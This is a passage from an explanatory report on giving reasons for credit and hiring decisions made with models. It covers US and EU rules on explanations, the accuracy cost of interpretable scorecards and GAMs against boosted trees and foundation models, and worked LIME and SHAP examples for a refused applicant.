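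MEASURE 3.3 treats appeals as a source of data about the model as well as a service to the person who complains. If 40 applicants successfully dispute the same kind of missed payment, the bank has probably found a fault in its records. The bank can notice this pattern only if its explanations are specific enough to tell applicants that a missed payment counted against them.

### Four principles for a good explanation

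The framework refers readers to NIST's 2021 report by Phillips and colleagues, whose four principles give more precise tests of an explanation.

The first, called "explanation", requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. It sets no standard for their quality, so a letter that gave "your score was too high" as its only reason would satisfy it, even if nobody could act on it.

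An explanation can be "meaningful" to its recipient but fail on "explanation accuracy", the report's term for faithfulness. For example, an applicant might easily understand a letter that gives high debts as the reason for her refusal, but the explanation would be false if the actual reason was her missed payments.

The principle of "knowledge limits" covers cases a system wasn't designed for and outputs in which it has too little confidence. The report illustrates both with a system that identifies birds. A picture of an apple is outside the system's subject, while a picture of a bird might be so blurred that any answer would be a guess. In the bank's case, the self-employed carpenter is an applicant the system wasn't designed for, and an ordinary employee with a very short credit history might be one it can't assess with enough confidence.

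An interpretable model has a large advantage on explanation accuracy, because its formula is the explanation, but a much smaller one on knowledge limits. A three-input logistic regression will calculate a probability for anyone once their debts, missed payments and years in work are entered, and the carpenter's 0.12 looks the same as a salaried applicant's. A person reading the formula could notice that it doesn't include employment status, but the bank would still have to build the warning separately, whichever model it used.

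Phillips and colleagues also applied their principles to people and found that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. This matters when a bank presents an officer's judgement as the remedy for an unexplained score. The officer's stated reasons for agreeing with the model may be no more faithful than a weak post-hoc explanation, and nobody can check them by rerunning her decision as they could a model's.

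### Has NIST changed the framework?

NIST is revising version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), according to a notice on the framework's page, but no new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Meanwhile, NIST has been adding profiles, which adapt the framework to particular technologies or uses. It published a profile on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026. Neither is aimed at lending or hiring. The White House's instructions for the revision concern other subjects, so there is no particular reason to expect MEASURE 2.9 to disappear, but a bank that builds a compliance programme around the framework's numbering may have to renumber it.

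### How voluntary texts acquire force

Lawmakers sometimes copy wording from a voluntary text into a binding one. The central phrase in the AI Act's definition of an AI system, about inferring from inputs "how to generate outputs", also appears in the definition the OECD adopted in November 2023. If a bank disputed in an EU court whether its scorecard infers anything, the court would be interpreting wording that also appears in the OECD's voluntary recommendation.

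A law can also refer to a voluntary text directly. Texas's AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. A lender with a scorecard would do better to rely on NIST's main framework, because a profile about generative AI would be of little use to it. The defence refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST, a federal agency, can change what counts as a defence under state law by revising the profile, without a vote in the state.

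Colorado had gone further with its 2024 AI act, which made the NIST framework one of the standards for judging whether a deployer's risk management was reasonable and gave a defence to companies that followed it. That law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises. The replacement shifts from broad risk-management obligations to disclosure and consumer rights, as the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains. Its duties on documentation, notices and human review don't refer to NIST. Companies that adopted the framework mainly to prepare for Colorado's law have lost much of their legal reason for doing so.

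Contracts may now be the more dependable route. The OECD observes in its due diligence guidance that business customers increasingly include AI risk management in their purchasing. A bank could make compliance with MEASURE 2.9 a condition of sale and sue a vendor that didn't comply. But the measure's requirement that a model be "explained, validated and documented" is too vague to settle a dispute. A better contract would name the explanation method, the test of its faithfulness and the result the vendor must achieve on that test, and entitle the bank to the reasons for each score.

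### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado's new duties start on 1 January 2027. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and computes scores, rankings, recommendations or similar outputs about people, if the output materially influences a decision on matters including credit, jobs, housing, education and public benefits. The definition includes systems that learned nothing from data, so a hand-written scorecard in a bank's loan software would be covered, although the same scorecard probably falls outside the EU's AI Act. The bill exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning, so a loan officer who works through the same points table in a spreadsheet may be exempt.

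After a refusal, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's part in it. The deployer must also explain how she can exercise her rights and get more information, such as the types and sources of personal data used. She can have factual errors corrected, though not the score itself. She can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

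The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the job, and look at the primary evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the "principal factors" behind it, although the company need not reveal source code or model weights. This standard is more concrete than anything in the OECD or NIST texts. If a bank uses a black-box model, someone has to work out what the principal factors were and get them right, because a reviewer who is given the wrong factors hasn't understood the output.

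The statute entitles the reviewer to more information than it does the applicant. The abandoned 2024 act would have required the deployer to tell the applicant the principal reasons for the decision. The new act requires only a description of the decision and the technology's role in it, which a bank could write without knowing why the model gave her that score. The attorney general must adopt rules on these disclosures by 1 January and could require more detail.

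Those rules are in dispute. The US Chamber of Commerce argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the draft of 6 October goes beyond the statute, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber fairly objects that this promise wouldn't bind anyone. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules.

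Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April and that enforcement is suspended. These are weak grounds for ignoring the January date, because Colorado has since replaced the law that xAI challenged. The attorney general has also described his enforcement priorities for the new law, which suggests he expects to enforce it. The act itself gives companies some protection. Until 2030 the attorney general must give them 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, and the act creates no new right for individuals to sue.

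California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but are narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it with the other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A company can therefore avoid the rules through real human involvement, as it can with Article 22 of the GDPR. California expressly requires that the person be able to interpret the output, and such a person is easier to find if the model is readable.

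Where California's rules apply, people can learn more than in Colorado. If someone asks, a business must explain how the system processed their information to generate the output, including its parameters and the specific result. It must also let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some uses in admissions and hiring.

### The reasons a US lender must give

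A refused loan applicant in any US state has an older and stronger right to reasons. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and added this right in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. A lender that refuses her must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. An applicant can sue a lender that breaches it.

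The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly bars lenders from giving as a reason that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score or didn't meet their internal standards. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't omit a principal reason because the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. American lenders were therefore legally required to give faithful explanations long before the term "faithfulness" was used in machine learning.

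However, the explanation can be very short. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of employment" is enough. It also doesn't have to give her figures, the cut-off or the change that would have got her the loan. According to the commentary, there is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help. The CJEU held that CK, the Austrian phone customer, was entitled to considerably more.

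The commentary also describes ways to pick the principal reasons from a scorecard. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or among all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. In this invented example, more points mean lower risk.

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
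|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 20 | 32 | 12 | 34 | 14 |
| Missed payments | 10 | 36 | 26 | 44 | 34 |
| Years in job | 15 | 18 | 3 | 35 | 20 |

Missed payments come first under either comparison. If the lender gives two reasons, the second is her debt ratio when it compares her with borderline applicants, and her short time in the job when it compares her with all applicants. The commentary allows both methods. So even a model that anyone can read doesn't produce a single correct list of reasons, and the lender has to choose a comparison. The scorecard's advantage is that the applicant's lawyer or an examiner can repeat the subtraction.

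Boosted trees don't assign points to each factor, so a lender that uses them needs an attribution method to do that. The lender has to choose a comparison there too, and also has to show that the attribution matches what the model did. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB acknowledged that some lenders rely on post-hoc explanations, but said they must be able to validate these approximations, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form if that wasn't the real reason.

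The CFPB might not pursue this actively today. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents as part of a broad move to issue less guidance. But circulars only interpret the law, and the requirement to give specific reasons is in Regulation B itself. Colorado's legislators relied on it in 2026, when they allowed a lender's federal notice to serve as the state notice if it also meets the state's requirements. The lender would have to add a sentence or two about the technology and the applicant's rights, since a list of reasons doesn't show whether software was involved.

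The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only credit. Job candidates have no general federal right to the reasons for a hiring decision, so in Colorado the reviewer may be the only person outside the hiring team who learns which factors lowered a candidate's score.

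## Building an interpretable model and measuring its cost in accuracy

None of these laws requires a lender to use an interpretable model, so the choice depends largely on the drawbacks of using one. The usual worry is that a model simple enough to read may predict default less well, and the lender would then refuse more people who would have repaid. A lender can measure this loss of accuracy on its own records, and the result depends a good deal on which kind of interpretable model it tries.

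### A scorecard for the refused applicant

The points scorecard is the simplest kind of interpretable model in common use. Suppose the bank starts every applicant with 50 points, where more points mean lower risk, and lends to anyone who ends with at least 20.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Debts above 40% of income | −15 |
| Each missed payment in the past 24 months | −10 |
| Under two years in the job | −5 |

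The applicant loses 15 points for her debts, 20 for her two missed payments and 5 for her short time in the job, which leaves her with 10, so the bank refuses her. An employee can also work out by hand what would have changed the result.

| Her situation | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As she applied | 10 | Refused |
| One missed payment fewer | 20 | Approved |
| Debts at 40% of income | 25 | Approved |
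| At least two years in the job | 15 | Refused |

Her short time in the job counted against her, but the bank would have refused her without it.

A table this simple leaves out information. Someone with debts of 41% loses the same 15 points as someone with debts of 90%. A missed payment always subtracts 10 points, although it may be a worse sign in a person who is deep in debt than in one who owes almost nothing. The table also uses only three facts about each applicant, and the bank probably knows more. A more complex model can use this extra information if it helps to predict default, so it may be more accurate.

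### How a computer finds the points, the rules or the curves

A lender that gets its points from a logistic regression has to round the weights. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that rounding tends not to give accurate models and describes a direct search for the best whole-number points:

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_p \in \{-10,\dots,10\}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_j x_{i,j}}\right) + \lambda \times (\text{number of non-zero } b_j)$$

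There are $n$ past borrowers, $x_{i,j}$ is fact $j$ about borrower $i$, and $b_j$ is the points for that fact. $y_i$ is 1 if the borrower repaid and −1 if not. The first part is the error that logistic regression also minimises, and it grows when the points favour borrowers who defaulted. The second part adds a penalty, $\lambda$, for every fact the scorecard uses, so a fact gets points only if it reduces the error by more than $\lambda$. The bank's scorecard would fit the permitted range if the bank divided every number by five. The score would then start at 10, the deductions would be 3, 2 or 1, and the bank would lend at 4.

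Decision trees and rule lists (a series of if-then statements in which the first match decides) have a similar formula:

$$\min_{f} \left( \text{share of past borrowers that } f \text{ misclassifies} + \lambda \times \text{size of } f \right)$$

The size might be the number of a tree's end points, or "leaves". If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A tree with three leaves that gets 20% of borrowers wrong scores 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23, and a tree with eight leaves that gets 17% wrong scores 0.17 + 0.08 = 0.25, so the small tree has the lower, and so better, score. If $\lambda$ were 0.001, the scores would be 0.203 and 0.178, and the large tree would be better. Somebody at the bank has to choose $\lambda$, because the data can't show how much accuracy a shorter explanation is worth.

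Both problems are hard because there are so many possible models. Older tree methods avoid the full search by picking one condition at a time. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do equally well, so a bank that tries only an old method may wrongly conclude that trees must be either large or inaccurate. Newer algorithms use mathematical proofs to rule out most candidates without testing them. One, CORELS, found the best possible rule list for a dataset from a Florida county in under a minute.

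A generalised additive model (GAM) gives up some brevity to get more accuracy. Instead of fixed points, each input has its own curve, and the model adds up the heights of the curves:

$$z = b_0 + f_1(\text{debt ratio}) + f_2(\text{missed payments}) + f_3(\text{years in job})$$

The sum $z$ then becomes a probability, as in logistic regression. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out, linear models and scorecards are special cases of GAMs. The scorecard's "curve" for debt is flat up to 40% and then drops by 15 points. A GAM's curve could fall gradually, so an applicant with debts of 41% would lose less than one with debts of 90%. The bank could print the three curves on a page, and an officer could read off the applicant's three values and add them up.

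There are several ways to train the curves. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses boosted trees but only one input per tree, so all the trees for debt add up to a single debt curve. It can also include a few terms for pairs of inputs, such as debt and missed payments. The model in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* uses a small neural network for each curve, with constraints that keep the curves smooth and, where the insurer wants it, always rising or always falling. A lender should also want to constrain the direction of its curves, because otherwise random variation in the records could produce a curve on which a third missed payment improves an applicant's score, which no officer could defend in a letter. *FlagGAM* (2026) replaces the curves with a small number of rules for each input, which makes the GAM more like a scorecard.

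These models aren't equally easy to read. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, classes decision trees as simulatable, meaning that a person can follow the whole model. It classes logistic regression and EBMs as only decomposable, meaning that a person can follow them part by part. This ranking is about right for small trees, but a tree with 200 leaves is harder to follow than a GAM with five curves.

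### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin's 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is the best-known argument for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. One of its objections to explaining black boxes is that a post-hoc explanation can't match the model perfectly, because one that did could replace the model. Its other objections concern how people use models and whether black boxes are more accurate.

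The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 facts about each person, mostly entered by hand. Rudin calculates that if people make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain at least one. The exact figure is 73% for 130 entries, compared with 3% for a scorecard with three inputs. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to take that into account, but Rudin suspects many of them don't know COMPAS leaves it out, which they could see in a readable model.

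CORELS produced a rule list from the Florida data that does the same job:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On that data, the list and COMPAS have similar true positive and false positive rates. The list is also free, and anyone can object to its rules. Many people would object to the first, which explicitly counts being male against a defendant.

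The comparison shows that courts gain little from COMPAS's length and secrecy. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because COMPAS isn't a machine-learning model. Experts designed it around questionnaires, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. Matching COMPAS is therefore easier than matching well-trained boosted trees. Rudin cites other studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well, but arrests may be so hard to predict that every method soon reaches the same limit on accuracy.

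The second example is closer to the refused loan. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won the competition's Recognition Prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on FICO's data. The finding is based on real credit records, but on only one dataset.

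Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. Every dataset has a set of models with close to the best accuracy, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. Different methods often perform about equally well while making different predictions for individuals, which suggests that this set is often large. A large and varied set probably includes functions that a simple model can approximate well, so a simple and accurate model often exists, even if finding it takes a lot of computation.

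Rudin presents this as a theory, not a proof. Somebody has to choose the margin that counts as "close to the best", so at most it follows that a simple model is nearly as accurate as the best one, not equally accurate. The group of models within that margin is also large partly because data are limited. A lender with ten million loans can distinguish between models that would seem equally accurate on ten thousand, and the simple ones may then fall outside the margin.

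If many models are equally good, a small change in the data can also lead the training procedure to a different one. The bank might retrain its scorecard in March and refuse the same applicant for debt instead of missed payments, with no change in overall accuracy. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage because it lets experts choose a model that makes sense to them. But it also means that the true reason for the applicant's refusal depends partly on the bank's choice of model.

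### Accuracy in the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Most credit scoring benchmarks use the AUC, which measures how often the model gives a higher risk to a borrower who defaulted than to one who repaid. Random guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant test, compares 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records, ranging from 1,000 to about 530,000 borrowers. The methods include tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. A bank gives such a network the records of its past borrowers along with those of the new applicant, and gets a prediction without training anything itself.

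| Method | Kind | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Interpretable if it has few inputs | 0.715 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.725 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 0.747 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.750 |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 0.764 |

TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. But XGBoost was only 0.010 ahead of logistic regression, so a bank could take on the work of explaining a black box and gain very little accuracy. When Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters until only one borrower in 400 defaulted, logistic regression (0.689) did slightly better than CatBoost (0.683), though TabPFN-3 stayed ahead of both at 0.718. Logistic regression also estimated the overall level of risk most accurately. Its average predicted default rate was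 within 0.1 percentage points of the actual rate, while TabPFN-3's was 1.4 points too low. A bank can correct that error with a separate adjustment, provided it notices the error.

Baesens and colleagues did not test a GAM, scorecard or sparse tree, so their figures show the loss in accuracy from using a linear model, not from using interpretable models in general. On the three datasets with the most inputs, they also replaced the inputs with at most 99 mathematical combinations of them, which made even the logistic regression impossible to interpret. In their review of earlier work, they note that new interpretable methods often lose little accuracy.

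For GAMs, the best evidence is in Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 datasets that includes several on credit default. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten times for every loss. It also reports how far each method's error could fall if it matched the best method on each dataset. These are the figures for models at their best settings:

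| Method | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 919 | 30.6% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |
| CatBoost | 1489 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 8.3% |

By these ratings, LightGBM would beat a linear model on about 97% of datasets and an EBM on about 80%. On the error measure, the EBM closes nearly three-quarters of the gap between linear models and LightGBM. With default settings, the EBM (1202) and LightGBM (1206) were rated about the same, so a bank that wouldn't tune its boosted trees has little reason to prefer LightGBM. CatBoost was well ahead of both even without tuning.

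If the same proportion held for the 14 loan datasets, an EBM would have an AUC of about 0.74, or 0.01 below CatBoost. This is a guess, since TabArena covers many subjects besides credit and ratings from different tests aren't exactly comparable. It fits with the FICO result, where an additive model had no measurable loss of accuracy.

The best black boxes have improved since then. In the October 2026 standings that *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, tuned LightGBM had fallen to 25th of 99 methods, and a foundation model called TabFM would beat it on about 89% of datasets. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that tuned CatBoost trails another foundation model, EXAONE-Tabular, by about as much. The gap between an EBM and the best available model has therefore almost certainly grown. But TabFM's lead over LightGBM is much smaller on BeyondArena, a larger collection of 142 datasets, where TabFM would win about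 67% of the time.

Some of these figures come from people presenting their own model, which Billa and colleagues warn can unintentionally bias a comparison. The same caution applies to the insurance model with a neural network for each curve, which its developers found more accurate than its rivals in most of their tests.

The foundation models may eventually help interpretable models too. According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), GAMformer uses the same approach to produce the curves of a GAM in a single step. This could most benefit small lenders with too few records to draw reliable curves, because pre-trained models have their largest advantage on small datasets. With 750 borrowers, Baesens and colleagues found that CatBoost scored hardly better than logistic regression (0.677 against 0.673), while TabPFN-3 scored 0.700.

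Billa and colleagues ran seven interpretable models on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking. EBMs had a slight advantage, naive Bayes (a basic probability method) did badly, and the others' results overlapped. None of the dataset properties they measured, including the number of inputs, reliably predicted which model would do best, so a bank has to try several.

Rudin objects that all such benchmarks use fixed datasets. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models to find and correct errors in the data improved the predictions far more. This is a good reason to build an interpretable model first, but a weaker reason to keep it, because the bank can also train boosted trees on the corrected data.

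### Measuring the gap on one's own data

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving up through generalized additive models (GAMs) to more complex ones, and measuring how much predictive performance improves at each step.

1. Set aside the most recent loans that are old enough for the bank to know whether the borrowers repaid. The models will have to predict future applicants, and a random sample of old loans hides any change in the economy. TabArena left out datasets that need this kind of split, which is one more reason not to rely on its rankings.
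2. Decide in advance how small a gap is too small to matter. Baesens and colleagues used 0.01 of AUC for one of their comparisons.
3. Train a scorecard, a sparse tree, a GAM, boosted trees and perhaps a foundation model on the older loans, with similar effort for each. A carefully tuned black box will always look good beside a scorecard that somebody made in an afternoon.
4. Read the interpretable models and look for anything absurd, such as a curve that rewards missed payments. Correct the data and train all the models again.
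5. Compare the models on the loans set aside. To see how much of the gap could be luck, redraw those loans at random many times, with repeats, and recalculate the gap each time.
6. Apply the cut-off that the bank would really use, and count how many people who repaid each model would have refused, in total and for groups such as women or younger borrowers.

Billa and colleagues found that sparse models take longer to train. The bank may also need to hire someone who knows how to build them. Rudin accepts these drawbacks but thinks analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. The bank can also use the comparison to document the trade-off in the AI Act's technical file. Rudin proposed a similar legal duty, under which a company that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

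The loans set aside cover only people the bank lent to, so the count in step 6 may not hold for all applicants.

### What a small gap means in refused loans

Even a 0.01 difference in AUC can change how many creditworthy applicants a bank refuses. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, 1,000 of them would default, and the bank sets each model's cut-off so that it refuses half of those 1,000. The bank will also refuse some of the 9,000 who would have repaid. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC determines how many.

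| AUC | Comparable model | Good borrowers refused, out of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.715 | Logistic regression | about 1,900 |
| 0.740 | EBM (a guess) | about 1,630 |
| 0.750 | CatBoost | about 1,530 |
| 0.764 | TabPFN-3 | about 1,390 |

Under these assumptions, a gap of 0.01 means that the bank wrongly refuses about 100 more people, or one applicant in a hundred. Choosing logistic regression over CatBoost would mean about 370 more wrongful refusals, so a bank that prefers a readable model for its applicants' sake would also harm some of them.

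On the other hand, even the most accurate model in the table wrongly refuses about 1,390 people, and all of them need a true reason for the refusal before they can challenge it. With the EBM, the bank would offset the 100 extra mistakes if clear reasons let it correct one in sixteen of its wrong refusals, beyond those it would have corrected with CatBoost. That may be optimistic, because most people whom a model wrongly refuses have no error in their file. They resemble borrowers who defaulted, and a clear explanation won't change that. Still, benchmarks measure only the model's first answer, so they overstate what accuracy is worth to applicants whenever people later find and fix mistakes.

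### Images, text and hundreds of inputs

All of this evidence comes from tables of facts with clear meanings. A points table for a photograph would need a row for each pixel, and a single pixel means nothing on its own. For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with typical examples it found in training. Given a photo of a bird, it might report that the head resembles the head of a known clay-colored sparrow, and such resemblances determine its answer. These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. But another neural network, which nobody can interpret, calculates how similar the two heads are, so people can follow only part of the calculation. The same problem arises with CVs and application letters. An employer can score a few facts from a CV, such as years of experience, but if a neural network extracts those facts,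 the scorecard explains only how they were scored.

Large numbers of inputs cause a different problem, because people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two, according to psychological research that Rudin cites. One of the datasets that Baesens and colleagues used has 2,986 inputs. A penalty on the model's size can cut these to ten, and the bank can measure how much accuracy is lost, but the loss may be large if the useful information is spread across hundreds of inputs. Rudin notes that a rule-based model can be large overall and still give each person a short explanation. This would suit an applicant, who needs only the rules that applied to her, better than a supervisor, who has to check them all.

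### Inputs that move together

A person can read a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the bank adds monthly repayments as an input. People with large debts usually make large repayments, so the two inputs carry almost the same information. One scorecard might take off 15 points for an applicant's debts and nothing for her repayments, while another might take off 8 and 7. Both would give nearly everyone the same score, but the applicant would see one large reason on the first and two smaller ones on the second. A model could even take off 20 points for debt and add 5 for high repayments, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that paying more each month makes her a safer borrower.

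Each of these explanations is faithful to its model, but none shows how much debt actually contributes to default. The two inputs overlap, so the data barely constrain how the model divides the weight between them. Statisticians call the equivalent problem in GAMs concurvity. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) cites work on it from studies of air pollution and deaths, and a training method that penalises it. For a lender, the practical remedy is usually to keep only one input from each overlapping group. Since the inputs in a group predict about equally well, the lender can choose the one that applicants understand and can change.

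### Gaming

Banks also worry that people will game a model they can read. An applicant who knew that the scorecard takes off 15 points for debts above 40% might borrow from her brother to pay off part of a loan, apply with declared debts of 40%, and be approved although she owes as much as before.

Rudin replies that a model people can game is probably badly designed, because improving a credit score should mean becoming a better borrower. Her argument holds for missed payments, which applicants can reduce only by paying on time. It is too optimistic about debt, because the bank sees only debts on record, and redesigning the scorecard would not reveal a loan from a brother. A GAM would help a little, because a gradual curve rewards applicants less for getting just below a particular figure than a sudden 15-point drop does.

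Keeping the model secret doesn't prevent gaming either. A bank that gives counterfactual explanations, as the CJEU suggested, reveals its thresholds one applicant at a time, whichever model it uses. Publishing a scorecard mainly speeds this up, because everyone can see all the thresholds on the first day, while applicants scored by a black box would have to compare the explanations they received.

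## Explaining a black-box model and testing the explanation

If a bank uses boosted trees because they are clearly more accurate than any readable model, it needs a post-hoc explanation method it can trust. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search, which all feed the model altered versions of an applicant's data and record how the output changes.

### The applicant's case

Suppose the black box uses three facts about the refused applicant: high debts (D), missed payments (M) and a short time in her job (J). It estimates her risk of default at 35% (not the 12% of the earlier example), and the bank refuses anyone above 20%. To find out what the model does without one of these facts, the bank replaces her value for that fact with the value for a comparison applicant, who has low debts, no missed payments and a long time in the job.

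| Facts present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| D | 8% |
| M | 12% |
| J | 6% |
| D and M | 30% |
| D and J | 10% |
| M and J | 14% |
| D, M and J | 35% |

High debts alone add 3 percentage points to the risk and missed payments alone add 7, but the two together add 25. The extra 15 points arise only from the combination, so any method that gives each fact its own number has to divide them between the two somehow.

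### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates the black box near one applicant with a model that people can read. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's data at random.
2. Get the black box's score for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from her.
4. Fit a short linear model to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

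In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z)=e^{-d(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $z$ is an altered copy, $d(z)$ is its distance from the applicant, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for using too many inputs. The bank has to choose $\sigma$, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

With only three facts, the bank can use all eight combinations and skip the random sampling. The results still depend on $\sigma$:

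| Effect of each changed fact on a copy's weight | D | M | J | Simple model's risk for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 15.5 | 2.5 | 29.8% |
| Halves it | 14.6 | 18.6 | 3.2 | 32.6% |
| Cuts it to a tenth | 19.2 | 23.2 | 4.5 | 34.8% |

The figure for debts rises from 11.5 to 19.2 points although the black box hasn't changed. The simple model in the last row comes closest to the true 35%, but it works only for people similar to the applicant. It would give someone to whom none of the three facts applies a risk of about minus 12%.

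Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if the black box is strongly non-linear even for cases close to the applicant's, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. A bank has little excuse for skipping this, because the calculation is quick. In 2016 a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies.

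### SHAP and the Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Here, the players are the three facts about the applicant, and the gain is the 30-point difference between the comparison applicant's 5% risk and her 35%. SHAP adds the facts one at a time and records how much each raises the risk. Because these amounts depend on the order, SHAP averages each fact's contribution over all possible orders.

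| Order | D adds | M adds | J adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, J | 3 | 22 | 5 |
| D, J, M | 3 | 25 | 2 |
| M, D, J | 18 | 7 | 5 |
| M, J, D | 21 | 7 | 2 |
| J, D, M | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| J, M, D | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 11.7 | 15.7 | 2.7 |

Before rounding, the averages sum to exactly 30. The Shapley formula does the same calculation without listing the orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

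$F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the predicted risk when only the facts in $S$ are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$. For debts, the formula gives

$$\phi_D=\tfrac13(8-5)+\tfrac16(30-12)+\tfrac16(10-6)+\tfrac13(35-14)=11.7$$

Lundberg and Lee showed that only this rule satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the gap in the prediction, a missing input must get no share, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. A bank can defend this rule better than one of its own, but the theorem does not specify what "missing" means, so the bank must still choose which comparison to use.

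An exact calculation needs a prediction for every combination of inputs, which means 8 predictions for three inputs but more than a million for twenty. Kernel SHAP estimates the shares from a sample of combinations. For boosted trees, TreeSHAP calculates them exactly and faster by using the structure of the trees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), reports that TreeSHAP's running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

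### Two ways to misread the shares

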